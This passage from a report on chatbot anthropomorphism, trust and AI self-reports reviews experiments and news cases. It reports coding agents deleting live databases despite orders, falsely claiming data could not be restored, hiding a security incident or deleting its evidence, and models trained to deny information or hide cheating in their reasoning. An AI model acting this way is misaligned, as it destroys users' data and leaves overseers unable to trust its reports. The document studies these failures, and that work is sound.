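The study can't show that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind affected whether anyone switched. Someone who knows a lot about language models may think ChatGPT has no feelings and also know that it is good at geography. A few hundred such people would produce the negative link with experience even if beliefs about feelings didn't influence anyone's choices. The link with intelligence could arise because people who had already found ChatGPT useful came to call it intelligent.

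The task was also narrow, as Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge. Participants faced no penalty for a wrong answer, and a capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence when the question is about a relationship or a low mood. The advice was just the name of a country, with no "I", apology or expression of feeling, so the study concerns beliefs people already held rather than beliefs created by humanlike text.

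### Showing people what a chatbot can write

Researchers can test whether a chatbot's output creates such beliefs by measuring them in people who have just seen some of that output. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work by Oliver Jacobs and others at the University of British Columbia, in which people attributed more mental capacity to a chatbot after as few as three answers from it.

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments with models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a model's answers, and others talked to a model themselves. Both kinds of exposure tended to increase how much mind participants attributed to the models. The increase was more consistent for agency than for experience, which rose only in some cases. One of the researchers describes the work in a column, *When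 Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026).

Reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than a live conversation. According to the column, this is because people left alone with a chatbot tend to ask it plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, and so see little of its humour or invention. The examples showed a wider range. This would also help explain why belief in AI sentience hasn't grown with chatbot use, if most of the new use is for looking things up.

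People differed a good deal in how much of a mind they saw, and those with more previous exposure to chatbots or a general tendency to anthropomorphize saw more. Jacobs also found, in the doctoral thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, though not more agency, and that this depended on how much they had used such models before. In the Replika trial, loneliness had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism, but the trial's more general measure could have hidden a link with experience alone.

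Reading a language model's answers may even change how people think about themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own capacities before and after reading such answers. Afterwards, they rated their own agency and experience higher but considered both less unique to humans. Being asked the same question twice can change people's answers, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why they considered these capacities less unique to humans.

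None of this work measured whether people who came to see more of a mind in the model were then more willing to take its advice.

### Videos about machines, tools and companions

The video experiment by Chen and colleagues also measured reliance. The companion video strengthened people's belief that models have cognitive capacities, such as remembering (from 4.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale), and emotional ones (from 1.6 to 2.2). The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers must have drawn some conclusions of their own. But the video didn't raise trust. People who watched it rated their trust in models' outputs at 4.3 on average, compared with 4.8 for people who watched the tool video.

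In August 2025, nine months after the first experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants. The companion video again increased mind attribution. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Independently of whether the answer was correct, half of its explanations contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that Jamaica had banned diving at a sunken city and then recommending dive tours there.

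| Video | Answers that agreed with Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, this is better evidence about cause than a correlation would be. It suggests that people can come to see more of a mind in language models without relying on them much more.

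It doesn't rule out a small effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models also agreed with Theta more often, while emotional capacities had no detectable link with agreement. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the cognitive link were causal, that increase would raise agreement by one or two percentage points under the published model. The estimates in the table are uncertain by about five points either way, so an effect of that size would have been almost impossible to detect.

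People in all groups agreed less often with self-contradictory answers, and the machine video's one effect was to widen this gap. People who had watched it agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine keeps people alert. That alertness could do little to help in this experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong.

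People also agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). The researchers had chosen questions that few people would know the answers to, and they suggest that participants may have started with mistaken beliefs. If so, Theta's wrong answers often confirmed what participants already thought. That would be another way to overtrust a chatbot, one that doesn't require seeing a mind in it.

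### Changing the words that describe AI

Critics often object when journalists and companies write that an AI "thinks" or "decides", because they worry that such verbs mislead the public about what these systems can do. Several experiments have tested this by changing how the AI is described while keeping the facts the same.

Stone gave participants a news story that described language models with either humanlike or computational metaphors. The framing didn't affect the mental capacities they attributed to the models. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that an experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) found humanlike product descriptions didn't change people's trust in AI products overall. They add that the effect may depend on the product and the wording.

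Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of opinions, with 815 American participants between January and May 2026. Most read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version of the articles stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other had "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants gave their opinions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

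The researchers compared the two versions on 13 outcomes. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers. Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words, and there was little sign that the humanlike articles led them to use more humanlike language.

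Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about the dangers of AI to check that reading could change opinions in one sitting. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The check is only partly reassuring, because none of the other 11 outcomes clearly changed. Even articles about catastrophe had no clear effect on opinions about responsibility or jobs, so it isn't surprising that swapping a few verbs had none either.

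Also, the experiment's questions were about policy and society, not about whether language models can think or feel, or whether people would follow their advice. The humanlike version could give someone a stronger impression of a mind without changing their view of who should pay for a chatbot's mistake. Of these experiments, only Stone's measured mind attribution.

Stone changed the metaphors in a news story, while the companion video stated outright that language models could be companions and described them as having intentions. People may overlook a figure of speech but notice an explicit claim, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Hou and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that a text's substance may matter more than its style.

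In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, participants received random feedback that supposedly came from a human, ChatGPT or another AI that the researchers presented as conscious. Participants' brain responses to the two AI systems differed, but the paper acknowledges that they may also have known other things about the systems that set them apart. A brain response to feedback also doesn't show whether someone would take an AI's advice.

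### Why talking may matter more than describing

No experiment has directly compared how a description of a chatbot and a conversation with it affect the same beliefs. There are still reasons to expect the chatbot's own output to have a larger effect.

By 2026, about half of American adults were using chatbots and could compare a journalist's choice of verb with their own experience. Chen and colleagues' second experiment screened out frequent users, so the people who watched its companion video had less experience to compare it with. Those who then briefly used the system, Theta, to help them answer questions rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than those who only watched the video, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

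Descriptions of a model also tend to lack the cues that readers respond to most. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises a survey in which people judged how conscious a language model seemed from its dialogue. Apparent knowledge mattered less than expressions of emotion and the model's reflections on its own thinking. An article that says a model "makes decisions" lacks both of these cues, which appear together in a first-person sentence such as "I was worried that I'd misunderstood you". The same cue made a model seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others, so an average effect near zero in this kind of experiment can hide strong reactions in both directions.

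Macrine cites a systematic review which found that people attribute beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none, most reliably when a system produces language and responds to what they say. A magazine article doesn't respond to its readers, and it takes only a few minutes to read. The British participants who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot had 20 sessions over a month to form an impression, and they ended up somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

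Jacobs and colleagues' comparison of reading and chatting complicates this argument. If reading selected answers can suggest a mind more strongly than a live exchange does, then what the chatbot writes may matter more than whether it is writing to the reader. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for spreadsheet formulas might see less of a mind in it than someone who has never used one but has seen screenshots of its strangest replies.

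## When a chatbot's account of itself is taken as testimony

People often see screenshots of a chatbot's strangest replies in the news, and many of those replies describe the chatbot's own conduct or feelings. In several well-known cases between 2022 and 2026, people took such a description as testimony, much as they would a statement from an employee or a witness.

### Grok's apology and its non-apology

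In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly there, to undress women and children in photographs. In one case, it posted a sexualised image of two young girls. A user then told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok wrote a letter that expressed deep regret, called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Someone else requested "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced that too: "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Other users had it rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic character from *Star Wars*. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints both letters and the requests that produced them.

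News outlets reported the regretful letter as an admission. Newsweek's headline used the word "Apologizes", as did The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026), though The Hill's article mentions in passing that a user had asked for the apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) used the word "admitted", but explained in the next sentence that the text came from a user's request and not from xAI.

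When another user raised similar concerns, Grok posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". That reads like a company statement, and CNBC reported that Grok "said it was 'urgently fixing' the issue". But Parker Molloy points out in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* that nobody at xAI had said so. Reuters asked the company for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica looked through the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Elon Musk and found no official acknowledgement.

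Grok's statement that it had posted the image was accurate, and people could confirm it independently. But its post was readers' only source for the review and the urgent fix. Techdirt cites a later count by Wired, which found at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress in under five minutes of Grok's output. Someone at xAI may have been working on a fix, but Grok's post wasn't evidence of that. Molloy argues that such headlines also help the company, since they suggest that someone has taken responsibility.

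A statement on a chatbot's account may come from the company rather than the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI's staff wrote the apology posted on Grok's account in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The company blamed a recent update, and so committed itself to that explanation. On the assurance view, a speaker's taking responsibility for a statement is part of the reason to believe it, so the July apology gives readers a reason for belief that the January one doesn't.

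### LaMDA's claim to be a person

Grok wrote what each user asked for. A user can also shape a self-report without meaning to, as Blake Lemoine probably did. Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was a person. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the edited transcript he published that June, he tells the model he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. It answers "Absolutely", and later describes a deep fear of being turned off, which it compares to death.

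Nitasha Tiku, who broke the story in The Washington Post, also talked to LaMDA. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. He may well have been right, but his explanation weakens his own evidence. If LaMDA gave people the answer they seemed to want, we would expect it to tell Lemoine it was a person, as it did, whether or not that was true.

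Lemoine knew that some of the model's stories were false. In the transcript, he reminds LaMDA that it has described being in a classroom, which never happened, and it replies that it was trying to empathise. He still believed its claims about fear. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. Google said its staff had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. It later dismissed him, citing breaches of its confidentiality rules.

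### The Replit agent that "panicked"

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write code, so its statements about itself often concern events that leave a trace. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when he found that it had deleted a live database, despite his order to make no changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked the agent to confirm that it had done this without permission. The agent's output confirmed this and listed the lost records, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also said that the agent had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

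Replit's agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He found that the rollback worked. Replit attributed the false claim to "hallucination", as SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025) reports. Replit had documented all along that a rollback would undo database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

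The agent correctly reported that it had deleted the database, but its claim that the loss was permanent was false. The published record doesn't show whether anything like panic took place. Headlines focused on the panic, but the false claim about the rollback could have done more damage, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. People tend to trust statements that count against the speaker, so the agent's admission of the deletion may have made the rest of its account more convincing, though we can only guess whether it had that effect on Lemkin.

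Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, suspects that Lemkin repeatedly pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. He thinks a model continues a conversation in character, so a conversation full of accusations and apologies leads it to play a character who makes mistakes. That would make both further errors and further confessions more likely. Goedecke offers no test of this, and Lemkin didn't publish all of his prompts, so outsiders can't tell how hard he pressed the agent.

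### A written confession at PocketOS

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, asked it why and published the answer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent quoted a rule against guessing, then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing".

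Much of the confession fits the other evidence. Crane published the deletion command, and he says the rules the agent mentioned match Cursor's documented instructions and his company's own. But the agent probably had the rules and the record of its commands in its context when it answered. An engineer with the same record could have listed the same broken rules without knowing anything about what went on inside the model. Only the agent's statement that it had "guessed" describes what went on inside the model, and nobody has checked it.

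The confession also left out most of what the engineers later repaired. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which explains that the agent had found an access token covering Crane's entire account. The interface the agent used deleted data immediately, while Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The backups were no longer visible but still existed. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had restored the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion. Crane himself blamed Cursor and Railway at length, so he didn't treat the confession as the full explanation.

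Headline writers still like to present AI systems as remorseful. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, though a copy survived on Dropbox. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the words of a "humbled agent".

All of these cases became news because someone lost data, a company behaved badly or the text was striking. Routine accurate self-reports, such as a coding agent correctly saying it renamed a file, don't make the news. The cases can show that people sometimes believe a self-report on poor grounds, but not how often self-reports are wrong or how often people believe them.

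### Whether a chatbot can admit anything

Mike Masnick argues in his Techdirt article that a language model can't apologise or confess, because it only produces plausible responses to prompts. The paired letters from Grok are good evidence for part of this, because if a user can replace an apology with its opposite by asking, neither letter commits anybody to anything.

The philosophy paper *Beyond Bullshit* also denies that chatbots can apologise, although they "apologize a lot". In one of its examples, a user opened a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. A person who apologises for a mistake normally has some idea of having made it, but Copilot apologised with no earlier answer in the conversation to look at.

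Masnick's argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore everything a model writes about itself. A sentence is an admission only if someone accepts responsibility by uttering it, but it can be informative without that, as long as it tracks the facts well. A smoke alarm cannot take responsibility for a fire, but it is still good evidence of one. Similarly, if a press officer can draft either an apology or a denial on request, those drafts are worthless as evidence, but the officer's answers to plain questions may still be informative.

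In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest describing such text as the lines of a character the model plays, so that "I" refers to that character. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A model may answer every question without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. In that case, "I was thinking of a mouse" would suit the game but would not report an earlier thought.

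"I panicked instead of thinking" may be a line of the same kind, since a remorseful employee in a story would explain a disaster that way. Role-play can still be harmful. Shanahan and his colleagues stress that a model playing a character with an instinct for self-preservation could do real damage if it can send emails or spend money.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against the opposite mistake. They criticise researchers who treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it lacks an ability, and researchers who discount a success because the model didn't get there in a human way. Their argument is about cognitive abilities in general, but applied to self-reports it implies that a model could have some accurate information about itself even if it gets it quite differently from a person, and that we should test whether it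 does.

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of themselves. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replace the option a participant chose with one they rejected, and many participants then explain why they preferred the replacement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these explanations are worded much like explanations of real choices. A fluent account is therefore poor evidence of accuracy in humans too. The paper adds that some reports being unreliable doesn't make all reports equally unreliable. The important questions are which information a report reflects and whether anyone can verify it.

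### Asking a model about its own processing

Researchers can test a model's report about its internal state only if they know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created the state himself. He recorded the activity inside Claude models while they responded to "Tell me about" followed by a particular word, then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

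At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The 20% rate is much better than guessing, because the model had to name one concept out of many and report the injection before it had written anything that gave the concept away.

A "yes" from this model is stronger evidence than a "no". If a researcher injected a concept in half of all trials, a "yes" would almost certainly be right, but a "no" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%, assuming the model denied an injection in the other 80% of injected trials. When Lindsey asked the vaguer question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without first explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

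Even correct answers came with details that nobody could confirm. The model described one injected concept as "overly intense", and in some trials it claimed an emotional reaction. Lindsey warns that it may have made these details up. A reader who learned that the model had named the concept correctly might well believe the emotion too, although the experiment verified only that the model had detected and named the concept.

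Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to excuses such as "I did it by accident". He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked about it. The model normally described the word as a mistake. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, it described the word as intentional. So the model's account of its intentions depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not only on the text. The injection also led the model to claim an intention it had never had.

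*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what such results establish. Lindsey's trials either contained an injection or didn't, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would score as well on detection as one that could tell someone had altered its activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers couldn't test Claude because people outside Anthropic can't access its internal activity, so the objection to Lindsey's own result remains untested.

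Singh and colleagues also discuss a more favourable experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others, who trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give one feature of a product over another. They then asked the models to state the weights. The stated weights were moderately accurate, correlating with the real ones at about 0.5, and the models couldn't have worked them out from the question. But the models may have stored the knowledge during training instead of observing themselves as they chose.

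Results are worse for smaller models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight and found that their direct reports of an alteration carried no information about whether one had taken place. In two of them, stated confidence did carry some information. One model's confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham alteration. A researcher could learn something from that difference, but a user who only asked the model what had happened would not.

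### Asking a model what it would do

A user might also ask a chatbot whether it would ever lie or delete a file without permission. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such forecasts on 12 models or model versions. They first measured how often each one misbehaved or made mistakes in different situations. In one test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. They then asked the models to predict their own behavior and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

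| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
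| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models did slightly worse on questions about themselves, where they should have done better if they had special self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly express a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting assistants in general but no better at picking out their own tendencies.

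Asking models about "you" consistently made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections, whatever the subject. First-person wording made the answers less accurate, separately from any effect it might have on readers.

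These were forecasts, and a model might be better at describing something it has just done. Training may also help. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training improved narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

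### Training models to confess

Developers have tried to make models' admissions more reliable. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises work at OpenAI by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of how the answer scored, so a model that took a shortcut had nothing to gain by hiding it. The summary reports low false-negative rates, meaning the models seldom misbehaved without confessing. Another team trained models to admit factual mistakes and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives.

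As with apologies, the value of a confession also depends on how often the model confesses to things it hasn't done. False confessions matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 100 tasks and confesses every time. If it also confesses falsely in 20% of the other 95 tasks, it will make 19 false confessions, and only about one in five of its confessions will be true. If it confesses falsely in 2.5% of them instead, about two in three will be true.

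Models can also learn to deny having information that they use. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to assume that the user was a woman and not to reveal this. The model used feminine forms when it translated a sentence into French, but when the user asked what gender it took them for, it replied that it had no information. Yet in its written reasoning, which many models produce before an answer, the model had written that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this.

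An AI judge that read this reasoning detected such lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Three methods that relied on the model's internal activity or on its probabilities for its answers scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favours the judge somewhat, because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

Training can shape a model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training on coding tasks, they penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. Counting only its open admissions would have made its behaviour seem much better than it was. Baker and colleagues advise developers against putting strong pressure on what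 models write in their reasoning.

### What to check a self-report against

Coding agents are the easiest case for comparing what an AI says it did with what it actually did, because the computer can record every command. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "unfaithful reporting" for claims about an agent's own actions and results that are false or that its records don't support. For example, an agent might claim that a fix works without having tested it. The problem is growing more important because many developers now barely review the code and rely mainly on the agent's report to know what it did.

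Omissions can be more common than false claims. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a test where researchers planted a file with the same name as a piece of software the agent needed, so that the agent could run the planted code by mistake. The agent ran it in 62 trials. In 46 of them (74%), the agent showed at some point that it was aware of a risk, but only 13 final reports (21%) mentioned the security problem. In some of those 13, the agent denied that the planted code had run, although independent logs showed that it had.

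Agents did better on a more ordinary set of tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small programming jobs, each with a tempting shortcut. Most never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so in 2 of 12 runs. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a problem, since an agent that did this a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of a clean record. In the same tests, a user insisted on something that the project's own documents contradicted. In six replies, Claude Code never went along with the user without pointing out the contradiction, while OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning it every time. An agent that gives in like this might also accept a false accusation about its own conduct, though the tests didn't cover that.

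In everyday use, misleading reports seem to cause serious harm only occasionally. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, who identified seven ways in which agents departed from what developers wanted, including in how they reported progress. Most episodes wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no damage. When the record shows that an episode was resolved, the user usually had to correct the agent explicitly.

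The right evidence depends on what the model has claimed.

| Statement | What could check it |
|---|---|
| "I deleted the database" | The command log and the database itself |
| "All the tests passed" | The recorded test results, or running the tests again |
| "The data can't be restored" | The host's documentation and an attempt to restore it |
| "We are fixing the safeguards" | A statement from a named person at the company, and the system's later output |
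| "I would never do that" | Measurements of what the model does in similar situations |
| "I panicked" | No ordinary log; at most, experiments on the model's internal activity |

A log is useful only if the agent can't change it. When the planted code ran in these tests, it left a marker file that a researcher could have looked for afterwards. The model gpt-5.6-luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its work in another. The researchers knew the code had run only because a separate system had recorded every file change.

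## Countermeasures and the evidence that they work

A developer can check a coding agent's report against a log, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a quarrel usually has no log. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed other protections, including plainer text, warnings, interfaces without a chat window, and laws. A good remedy for overtrust would make readers reject more wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. Few of these proposals have been tested for both effects.

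### Taking out the humanlike wording

Some developers wrote rules against humanlike claims before ChatGPT existed. Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, was not supposed to claim feelings, a body or a life history. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) found 11 papers that proposed such changes to a system's output, but only five had tested whether the changes made the system seem less human.

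To find more ideas, the team, whose leader also led the work on HumT and DumT, asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. Each participant rewrote four replies, and each of the 700 replies went to two participants. For about 80% of the replies, at least one of the two found something humanlike.

The researchers sorted these edits and the earlier proposals into 28 types. Participants nearly always removed "I". They also cut "we", apologies, "Great!" and questions such as "What do you think?". One rewrite replaced "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input." Some people corrected spelling and arithmetic because they considered mistakes human.

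The rewrites also show how easily this kind of editing goes wrong. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 so that it had been a "young AI" in those years, which still gives it a childhood. Two participants changed the meaning of a reply that began "I can't be benevolent and dictator" in different ways. One changed the opening to "An AI chatbot cannot", which makes the sentence about chatbots, while the other used "It is impossible to", which makes it about dictators in general.

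Other edits removed useful information. Participants deleted statements about a system's limits, such as "I am only fluent in English", because judging one's own abilities seemed human. Many removed expressions of uncertainty for the same reason, although in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure" helped people reject wrong answers.

Cheng and colleagues collected these edits as ideas for later experiments, and didn't measure whether readers saw less of a mind in the edited text or trusted it less. Earlier experiments answer only part of that question. Ibrahim and colleagues removed many humanlike behaviours but didn't measure trust. Cohn and colleagues did measure it, but they replaced only "I".

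Plainer text may also have drawbacks for users. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers should adjust humanlike cues to suit a system's purpose and competence instead of removing them. They cite work in which humanlike systems gave students realistic practice, helped patients keep to their treatment and strengthened the relationship between patient and therapist in psychiatry. These benefits don't show that a plainer system would have done worse. Matching cues to competence is also hard with a general chatbot, because it may be excellent at geography and poor at drug doses in the same conversation.

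The month-long British trial is better evidence of what people lose when a chatbot is made colder. They found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones but no more helpful. Someone asking a single factual question may therefore lose very little by using a plain chatbot. A language tutor is different, because students who get bored and stop practising won't learn much from it.

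### Warnings and labels

Companies more often leave the text alone and add a warning. As of January 2026, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer on 508 German adults in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. A randomly chosen group also read that the sources of ChatAI's data were unknown and might be of poor quality.

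The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found ChatAI or how credible they found its information. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests it lowered trust by between 0 and 0.3 standard deviations. Participants' general attitude to chatbots was much more strongly linked to their ratings.

One possible reason is that people didn't take in the disclaimer. When the researchers asked participants whether they had received information about ChatAI's data sources, 55% failed the check. The disclaimer still had no significant effect among those who passed, but they were fewer than half the participants, so that analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. Greussing and colleagues also suspect that the wording was too general, since research on misinformation has found that warnings about specific claims work better than generic ones.

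This experiment has a more basic problem as a test of disclaimers. Everything ChatAI wrote about sunscreen was correct, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made participants' judgments worse. In the invented example from the start of this report, a reader of the friendlier wording accepted 76 of 80 right answers and 17 of 20 wrong ones. Suppose a general warning makes her reject an extra tenth of the answers of each kind. She now accepts 68 right answers and 15 wrong ones, losing eight right answers to avoid two wrong ones. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for recipes. A warning that appeared mainly on wrong answers would do much better, but the developer would need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

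Labels that identify the writer as an AI can have a clearer effect. In February 2024, Greussing and colleagues gave 1,059 new participants the same sunscreen information, attributed either to ChatAI or to a scientist. Trust averaged 5.11 out of 7 for ChatAI and 5.64 for the scientist, although the researchers had expected people to trust ChatAI more because it would seem more objective. Participants may have been responding to the scientist's title of professor as much as to the AI label. But the researchers cite a 2025 study in which people rated arguments about vaccination as weaker with an AI label than with no label.

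Other results on warnings are mixed. In a 2019 experiment that Greussing and colleagues describe, people primed to doubt a robot newsreader's accuracy found its news less credible and were less inclined to act on it. A 2025 study of AI-generated text found that disclaimers had no consistent effect. Liao and Sundar's warning icon had almost no effect on people reading false health advice, but a button that let them check the advice made them more sceptical.

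Another approach is to teach people how language models work before they use one. The "machine" video in the experiment by Chen and colleagues was a very short lesson of this kind, and its only effect on reliance was to make people warier of self-contradictory answers. A full course in AI literacy might achieve more, especially if students practised finding errors. To show that it reduced overtrust, researchers would have to test the students on fluent, consistent answers that were wrong, because readers are least likely to question those.

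### Interfaces without a conversation

Some researchers think the problem is the chat window itself, which a warning leaves in place. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chat layout, together with words like "I" and "me", creates the illusion of a conversation partner. A chatbot also usually gives one answer, whereas a search engine lists sources that the user has to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas.

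They propose more tools with sliders, rule editors, simulations and structured queries, with ordinary language as an extra. Some products already work partly this way. Google's NotebookLM is built around documents the user uploads and cites them in its answers, and Anthropic's Claude Design lets people edit a generated design directly.

A tool for checking doses, for example, could ask for the medicine and the patient's age and weight, then display the recommended range beside the relevant part of the leaflet. The result wouldn't read as a person's assurance, and a user could change the weight to see how much it affected the range. But the form couldn't answer questions its designers hadn't foreseen, such as whether to repeat a dose after vomiting. It might also look as dependable as a calculator even if a language model supplied the numbers.

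Ghosh and colleagues support their proposal with arguments and examples rather than an experiment on users. The German sunscreen study offers some indirect evidence. Half the participants in its second group watched the information appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators, and the others saw it all at once under headings. People considered the chat more objective and trustworthy, whether it came from ChatAI or the scientist, although the researchers had predicted that it would seem less objective. So a conversational format can raise trust without any change in the information, as critics of chatbots fear. However, both versions were text, and neither resembled a slider or a form.

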